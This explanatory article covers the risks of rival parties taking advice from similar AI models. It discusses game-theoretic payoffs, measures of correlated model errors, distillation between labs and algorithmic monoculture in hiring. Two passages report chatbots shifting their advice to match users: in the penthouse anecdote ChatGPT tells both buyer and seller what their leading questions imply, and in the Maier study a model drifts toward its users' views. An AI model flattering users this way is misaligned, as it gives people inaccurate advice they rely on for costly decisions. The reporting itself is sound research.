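# Risks when opposing parties rely on AI advisors built from similar models

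## What it means for opponents to share an advisor

An AI advisor is an AI model that recommends a move to a person or organisation, which then decides what to do. Parties with conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller, two competing firms or two rival states, may take advice from the same model or from similar models, which tend to give the same answers. Their decisions then have a common source even if the parties never communicate. Researchers study whether this leads rivals to repeat one another's mistakes, choose the same option when they would do better to choose differently, or cooperate more easily, sometimes at a third party's expense. They also study who would gain if the parties used different models.

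The sale of a New York penthouse is a small example. Lake (2026), in *A ChatGPT prompt almost killed Ryan Serhant’s $50 million NYC penthouse deal*, reports the story as the estate agent Ryan Serhant told it at a conference that June. The buyer and seller had agreed on $50 million after a hard negotiation. The buyer then asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether that was too much. It said yes, and the buyer's broker called to withdraw. The seller then told ChatGPT that the buyer had withdrawn on its advice, and asked whether $50 million was too little. It said yes again. Serhant saved the sale with data on off-market deals that the chatbot did not have.

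This is one broker's anecdote, and brokers have an interest in its conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. Each client asked a leading question, and the model gave each the answer their question suggested. Opponents can therefore receive opposite advice from the same model. Had both asked what the flat was worth, they would probably have received much the same figure, and any mistake in it would have misled them both.

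### How often opponents consult the same product

A few products serve most chatbot users. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic in 37 countries, finds that users of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude account for essentially all visits to chatbot sites. On average, 28% of the population visited at least one of the three in January 2026, up from roughly 18% a year earlier. Practical advice was the most common use of ChatGPT, at 28.1% of requests, according to OpenAI data reported in Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

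One can use market shares to estimate how often two opponents choose the same chatbot. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6% of October's web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. If two parties each picked a chatbot independently in those proportions, they would pick the same one with probability 0.566² + 0.247² + 0.117², or about 40%. Graphite's estimate, in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), includes phone apps and gives ChatGPT more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots, which raises the probability to about two in three.

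Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell from roughly 76% to 53% within a year as Gemini and Claude grew. But all these numbers describe consumers. The OECD's measure leaves out models that companies build into their own software, so it reveals little about two firms' pricing tools or two ministries' planning systems. One product may also run several models. The 40% is therefore only a rough guide to how often opposing individuals share an advisor.

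### Degrees of sharing

The closest form of sharing is a single running system that sees both sides' data. Online advertising already has something like this. Advertisers delegate their bidding to a platform, and *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one platform may bid for several advertisers competing for the same slot. Because such a system makes decisions for competing clients, it can deliberately give them different instructions, telling one to bid and another to hold back.

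Copies are separate instances of one model, and each may have its own instructions and information. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used copies in a market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's instance. In the run that counted, every instance was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5. The buyer's and seller's copies had the same habits of reasoning but separate instructions.

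Opponents' advisors are rarely exact copies of each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) says that two language models would need to share the underlying model, its numerical precision, the software around it and the prompt to be exact copies. Opponents almost never write the same prompt, and in the penthouse case the prompt alone reversed the answer.

Models of one family are related even more loosely. Examples are a company's large and small models, or two firms' products built on the same base. They share much of their training but can differ in ability. In two further runs, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.5 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 into the same market, which shows what can happen when related models are unequal.

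Finally, models from different companies may behave alike, even with no formal connection, because their makers trained them on overlapping data. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked to make a free choice, such as naming "any city in the world", pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time, compared with 14% for pairs of people. Opponents who use chatbots from different companies therefore avoid only part of the similarity.

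### Advisor and agent

A model that makes the move itself is an agent. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* presents a framework by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch, which distinguishes AI that bargains for a party from AI that coaches a negotiator, supports a team or mediates between the sides. These roles differ in how much authority the AI has. In Project Deal, the instances never went back to their owners for approval, so any traits the copies shared directly affected the 186 deals they struck.

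An advisor's recommendation takes effect only if a human decides to follow it. Suppose two opponents receive the same recommendation and each follows it with probability *f*, independently of the other. Both then follow it with probability *f*², which is 81% at *f* = 0.9 but only 25% at *f* = 0.5. As *f* falls, the link between the models' similarity and the parties' actions therefore weakens faster than *f* itself.

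The size of *f* depends on the decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. They rated the model far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

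The model's advice also changed in conversation. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it named a sum in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to what human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated its users' views. If so, two copies that would give identical answers in a laboratory test can give different advice once each has talked to a different client, which is roughly what happened over the penthouse.

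This calls for caution because people have their own views about generosity, whereas a manager who does not know what a competitor will bid may be much readier to defer to an advisor. If a party approves every recommendation, its advisor is effectively acting as its agent. Shaki and colleagues assume in their theory that clients follow the model's advice, and they cite an experiment in which participants went along with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases.

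### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. It can be a fixed choice or a mixed strategy, in which the player picks at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

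*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) notes that players in a mixed Nash equilibrium randomise independently. If two players' choices come from copies of one model, this assumption can fail without either player noticing.

A second concept for linked choices is the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their own part in it. This is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights are the usual example. A driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to see red, and neither gains by ignoring the light. A single system that advises both sides could act as the mediator, but separate copies could do so only with an outside signal that tells them apart.

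### Four kinds of game

In the tables below, the first player chooses the row and the second chooses the column. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

In a **coordination game**, the players gain by choosing the same action, as when two firms need to choose the same technical standard for their products to work together.

| | Standard A | Standard B |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
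| **Standard B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin and they match half the time. If both always receive the same advice and follow it, they match every time and each gets a payoff of 1.

In a **divergence game**, both players do better if they choose differently. For example, two delivery firms must each send a van down one of two narrow roads, and both lose time if they pick the same one.

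| | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| **North road** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **South road** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The firms do best when their vans take different roads, but the table doesn't determine which firm should go north. If each firm tosses a coin, each earns 1/2 on average. If both are advised to take the same road, they meet every time and earn nothing, so they would do better tossing coins. Ballestero and colleagues prove more generally that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same input receive the best possible payoff in coordination games and the worst possible in divergence games. Determinism matters because if both firms are advised to toss a coin and each tosses its own, they may still take different roads.

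In the **prisoner's dilemma** each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If both players follow identical advice, neither can exploit the other. They earn 2 each if the model advises cooperation and 1 each if it advises defection. A model that treats the opponent's move as fixed will advise both clients to defect. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. If the players are two shops and "cooperate" means charging a high price, their customers pay more.

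A system that considers all its clients' interests together has reason to advise differently from one that serves each client separately. Shaki and colleagues examine two providers, one advising 90% of the people in each role of a prisoner's dilemma and the other 10%, where each provider maximises its own clients' total payoff. The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so it tells them to cooperate, while the small provider tells its clients to defect. With the payoffs in the table above, the large provider's clients average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and the small provider's average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The large provider's clients therefore do better than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection, but the small provider's clients do better still. In a coordination game where the majority choice wins, the large provider's clients have the advantage instead. If every provider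 advises people in only one role, the equilibria are those of the original game. Shaki and colleagues offer a theory of where AI advice might lead, and do not claim that today's chatbots maximise their clients' total payoff.

In a **zero-sum game**, one player's gain is the other's loss. A penalty kick is an example. The striker chooses the row and the goalkeeper chooses the column, and for both players, left and right mean the striker's left and right.

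| | Keeper left | Keeper right |
|---|---|---|
| **Striker left** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Striker right** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Suppose a goalkeeper facing a penalty gets 1 for diving to the side the striker picks and −1 otherwise, and the striker gets the opposite. In the only equilibrium, each picks either side with probability 1/2, and both average 0. If the striker went left 60% of the time, a keeper who always dived left would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per kick. If both receive identical advice, the keeper saves every shot. In rock-paper-scissors, identical advice makes every round a tie, so both players average the same as in equilibrium. Sharing an advisor therefore never makes both sides of a zero-sum game better off or both worse off. It can only move payoff from one side to the other, in favor of the side that benefits when their choices match.

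Being predictable puts a party at a disadvantage even when opponents don't share an advisor. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares people and language models at rock-paper-scissors. The next move depended significantly on the result of the previous round for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. An opponent with access to the same model can easily study such a pattern.

### Shared errors, shared actions and known similarity

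"Similar advisors" can mean that the models make the same errors, that they choose the same actions, or that the parties know their advisors are alike. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, and an argument about one often fails for another.

Two models share an error when both miss the right answer in the same direction. If a buyer's and a seller's advisors both value a $50 million flat at $40 million, the two parties still act differently, because one makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it. A sale at that price shifts money from the seller to the buyer. Parties can also act alike when neither has made a factual mistake. The two delivery firms may both receive an accurate estimate that the north road is quicker and block each other on it, and a more accurate model would not help.

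Knowing that an opponent's advisor is similar can change what a party ought to do. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who is sure that the opponent will decide the same way may reason that cooperating will give a payoff of 2 and defecting a payoff of 1. Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a score for how similar their opponent was to them. Six of them always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were facing an identical copy in coordination and divergence games, the models' written reasoning changed considerably, but the outcomes hardly did.

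The difference between the games may explain this. Knowing that the opponent is a copy gives a player a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but no reason to prefer the north road to the south in the divergence game, since the copy has the same knowledge and no better way to choose. In the penthouse case, the seller knew that the buyer had consulted ChatGPT and said so in the question, but the answer still favored the seller.

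## How alike current models are, and why

Two advisors can agree often without sharing errors, because good advisors agree mostly when both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, compared with 25% for two models with 50% accuracy. Agreement therefore rises as models improve, whether or not they become more alike, so researchers look at the models' mistakes instead.

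### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two advisors answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each advisor gets 80 right.

| | Second advisor right | Second advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First advisor right** | 72 | 8 |
| **First advisor wrong** | 8 | 12 |

Both fail on 12 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those, they agree on 72 + 8 = 80 questions.

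One measure is how often the advisors agree when both are wrong. Here they agree on 8 of 12 such questions, or 67%. Advisors that picked among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. This measure doesn't reflect how often both fail, so two advisors that were both wrong on only three questions, and gave the same answer on two of them, would also score 67%.

The error correlation ρ fills that gap. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists that have a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models err together, given their error rates p₁ and p₂:

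P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so ρ = 0.5. If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and both advisors would be wrong on 4 questions instead of 12. The drawback of ρ is that two different wrong answers to the same question count as a shared error.

Goel and colleagues devised a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also distinguishes between wrong answers. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

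κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. In the example, c_obs is 0.80. Independent advisors would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 of them, so c_exp is 0.653 and κ = 0.147/0.347 = 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Two independent advisors with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of questions, more often than the pair in the table, but their κ would be 0.

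The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model puts 51% on the first of two options and the other puts 49% on it, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA gives this question an observed agreement of 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.5, while comparing only the top choices would give 0.

### Results for earlier models

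Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Both baselines give every wrong option an equal chance of being picked, but people and models alike find some wrong options more plausible than others, so part of the excess agreement comes from the questions.

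Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most in their errors. On Helm, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. A party that wants an advisor unlike its opponent's therefore has to choose between accuracy and difference, since the best models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

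Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty is unlikely to explain most of this trend. Strong models might fail only on the hardest questions, where all models fail, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

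Opponents often ask AI advisors about the future, rather than questions with known answers like those on multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

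Spiro's measure of error exaggerates the models' similarity. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both models' errors contain the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters each toss their own coin for each question to choose between 40% and 60%. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96, because the outcomes vary much more than the forecasts do. The human range used for contrast comes from earlier research rather than these 568 questions, so it may not be comparable. Kim and colleagues' third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, has a similar problem, since they subtracted the same human rating from the ratings of both models being compared.

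Spiro's evidence of a common bias is more convincing. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If two opponents asked different models whether a law would pass or a rival would launch a product, both could therefore overestimate the chance.

### Results for newer models

Companies have since replaced most of these models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer ones from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different families (0.46 and 0.38) than between models from the same family (0.53 and 0.40).

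A whole group of models can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model failed. This was about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. The models also may not have given the same wrong answers. Still, in a market with many firms, pairwise figures may understate the chance that every firm's advisor is wrong at once.

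*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a better comparison between models and people than Spiro does, because it uses the same questions for both. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) converts the average correlation ρ among *k* models into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is about 2.2 for these nine. Across three sets of questions, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while Kohli's estimate for panels of ten people was 4.0 to 5.8. People's errors on these questions are therefore also correlated, but less than the models' errors. For two advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 1.4 votes.

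In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Comparing forecast probabilities directly avoids the problem of the shared outcome. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and an open model with extra training in forecasting differed more. In a search for the best combination of five forecasts, excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro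 lowered it by less than 0.1. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals, but they suggest that some leading models are much closer substitutes than others.

Better models do not always make more similar mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best models, on 62 tasks, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. This is evidence about a single pair, though, and Kohli found Claude and Gemini to be the most alike on a different task. The similarity between two advisors evidently depends on what their clients ask.

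Two models whose errors are less correlated may still share almost as many errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on true and false claims. They inferred whether each model accepted a claim from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the claim. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

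The formula for joint errors helps explain this. If two models each err 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.36 means that both err on 9.8% of questions, and a correlation of 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family errs 25% of the time, the figure at the lower correlation is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. A party that chooses a less accurate advisor because it is different may share almost as many errors with its opponent while making more of its own.

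### Which pairs fail together

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict models' shared errors from their ordinary writing. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' responses together, since responses that share patterns compress well as a pair. They then corrected for length and the mix of characters by repeating the procedure with the bytes shuffled.

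On ten unrelated tests, models whose writing shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answer. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) with ability and differences in meaning held constant. This modest effect weakened with some other compressors. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers (correlation −0.019 with ability held constant). If two advisors give different answers to open questions, a client therefore can't conclude that they have different weaknesses.

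Some of the apparent similarity between models comes from how they are tested. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which researchers might take as a sign of missing knowledge. Ali found none in 12 runs where one model answered every question with a separate random draw. The groups appeared in all three runs where the questions shared either worked examples in the prompt or a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

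Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall ability came from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it looked accurate on questions whose correct answer was A. Ali then moved the correct answer through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model was right every time. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of near-duplicates.

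Ali's test shows that letter preferences can look like shared gaps in knowledge, since two models that both favor "A" when guessing will agree on wrong answers. It does not overturn Kim and colleagues' 60%, which concerns pairs of models rather than groups of questions. A shared seed can also matter outside the laboratory. If two delivery firms' copies of a model received the same prompt and seed, and each simulated a coin toss to choose a road, they could get the same result.

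### Causes of similarity

**Overlapping training data** is the explanation researchers mention most often, but it remains a conjecture. Companies train their models on large parts of the same public internet, and Spiro suggests that the models absorb the same narratives and assumptions from it. Tieman and Markou call the convergence of training data an intuition, and Ali did not test why near-duplicates fail together. Spiro's indirect evidence is that, across five topics, the models' biases correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. The models may have learned these biases from people, but five data points are too few to establish that.

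**Similar preference training** is also a conjectured cause. After initial training on text, companies train these base models to give responses that people rate highly, which may push different models toward the same habits. In Goel and colleagues' data, similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. But *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which compares models' responses and their claims about their own identity, found more signs of copying in base models than in further-trained ones, and concluded that fine-tuning can make models less alike. Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference training.

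**Shared open weights** have much clearer effects. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a company publishes them, others can build products on the same base. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models, one of them a version that also handles images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. Those models' common origin is public, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Buyers can't always tell from the brand whether two advisors are related.

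The effect of a shared architecture is harder to assess. Models with the same base architecture made more similar errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but they may also share weights or training data. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In an experiment described in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 students learned from the same outputs of one teacher and ended up closely aligned with the teacher and with one another. However, the students also started from identical weights, which rival companies' models usually don't.

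In distillation, whether a student picks up a particular error from its teacher depends on the training method. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained teachers to make a specific error in lists, then trained students with one of two methods. Forward KL penalises a student for missing things the teacher does, while reverse KL penalises a student for doing things the teacher rarely does. When the teacher made the error in 48% of samples, forward KL students made it in 25% by the end of training. When the teacher made it in 78%, forward KL students made it in 63%. Reverse KL students never made it in 800 samples per run.

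There is also evidence that companies distil competitors' models, including those from other countries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical data, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which is an undisputed source of similarity within a model family.

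*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot in September of wide-scale distillation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. A Reuters review, summarised in News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), also found that Chinese developers were training smaller systems on American models' outputs, but did not establish how common the practice is.

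An American and a Chinese advisor may therefore be related even if each government chose a domestic product. But the accusations do not show how similar the resulting models' judgements are. The campaigns that Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, and a student model could learn those skills without adopting its teacher's view of a crisis. Similarity also does not prove distillation. Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those two were also close to each other.

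### Whether forecasters adopted the models' errors

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the forecasters' collective prediction before that November with their prediction after the start of February 2023. The predictions had moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But good forecasters move toward the truth as events unfold, so they may approach a model's forecast without consulting it.

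After Spiro controlled for movement toward the actual outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. For every 10 percentage points separating the forecasters' earlier prediction from the models' forecast, the forecasters moved 0.23 points toward the models. The 95% interval ran from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points toward them.

This null result is weak evidence that people ignore AI advice. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the study would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need around 500 questions. The models that made the forecasts also did not exist in February 2023, so nobody could have consulted them then. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a chatbot, since their average squared error was 0.084, about half the 0.161 of Claude, the best of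 the three models.

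## Shared errors among competitors

Suppose two rival insurers each ask an AI advisor whether a new housing estate is at risk of flooding, and each advisor misses a real danger 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both insurers miss the danger 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.8, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.2% of the time.

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.8 |
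|---|---|---|
| **Both miss** | 1% | 8.2% |
| **Only one misses** | 18% | 3.6% |
| **Neither misses** | 81% | 88.2% |

An insurer that misses a flood risk its competitor sees will sell cover too cheaply, attract the riskiest houses and fall behind. If both miss it, both have to pay claims after a flood, but neither falls behind the other. An insurer that mainly wants to keep level with its rival might therefore prefer an advisor similar to the rival's. Homeowners who need at least one solvent insurer would prefer the two companies to use different advisors.

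Each insurer still misses 10% of dangers, so correlation does not change the average number of mistakes. Correlation does harm when both insurers missing the same danger is worse than their missing different ones, or when one could have learned from the other. If the first insurer has missed a danger, an independent second advisor catches it 90% of the time, and the second insurer's much higher quote may make the first check again. With a correlation of 0.8, the second advisor catches it only 18% of the time. The two quotes then usually match, and each insurer may take the match as confirmation.

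Most measured correlations for current models are below 0.8. At 0.4, close to the averages that Chen and Kohli found, both advisors would miss the danger 4.6% of the time.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or near-identical algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can hurt competitors even without an unexpected shock, when the algorithm works as intended.

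In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms see only rankings that contain errors. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that a vendor offers to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

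As an example of what can go wrong, suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0, and the rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire, with the row firm's value first.

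| | Own evaluator | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Own evaluator** | 124.1, 124.1 | 122.9, 127.7 |
| **Shared algorithm** | 127.7, 122.9 | 123.6, 123.6 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each gets 123.6, which is less than the 124.1 each would get if both used their own evaluators. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, although the loss is under half a percent. Their combined hires are worth most, about 251, when only one firm uses the algorithm. The other firm then gets the lowest payoff in the table, so neither would volunteer to be the one that keeps its evaluator.

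Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of evaluator accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because that competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

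The proof begins with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the evaluators. Suppose the first firm has hired the algorithm's top candidate. If the second firm also uses the algorithm, it gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator, it gets that evaluator's first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about who is best. By the first condition, it does better with its own evaluator. A firm that hires first does equally well either way, so at equal accuracy, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm is better off using its own evaluator.

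Now let the algorithm improve. A nearly perfect algorithm would be worth using even if the competitor had it too, so at some accuracy in between the firm is indifferent. Let U_H be the average value of the first firm's hire when it uses an evaluator. Let U_AH and U_HH be the average values of the second firm's hire when it uses an evaluator and the first firm used the algorithm or an evaluator, respectively. At the point of indifference,

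total value with two algorithm users = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = total value with two evaluators

The equality holds because the firm is indifferent, and the inequality follows from the second condition. If the algorithm is slightly better, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than it would be with two evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

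The theorem shows that such algorithms exist, but they may be rare. In the three-candidate example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between roughly 59% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

### Reading the same documents

The loss can be larger when the common source has no advantage in accuracy. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which half the applicants are highly productive and two firms together have enough jobs for half the applicants. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. It scores every applicant as 1 if productive or 0 if unproductive, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two agents' scores are identical if they read the same documents,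 and the noise is independent if they read different ones.

When both agents read CVs, the firms make offers to the same people. They fill their jobs with a cutoff score of 0.5, which 69% of productive applicants and 31% of unproductive ones meet. When one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, each applicant has two chances, so the firms must raise the cutoff to about 1.05 to avoid hiring too many people. At that cutoff, 73% of productive applicants and 27% of unproductive ones qualify on at least one of their two scores. Since half the applicants are productive and half get jobs, productive workers make up 69% of each firm's workforce when the agents read the same documents and 73% when they read different ones.

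Both firms therefore gain from using different information, as do the productive applicants who would otherwise not have been hired. But some successful applicants are worse off because they can no longer choose between the firms. Everyone who gets an offer gets two when the agents read the same documents, but when the documents differ, about three-quarters of those hired have only one offer, and for half of them it comes from the firm they like less.

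### Limits on the size of the loss

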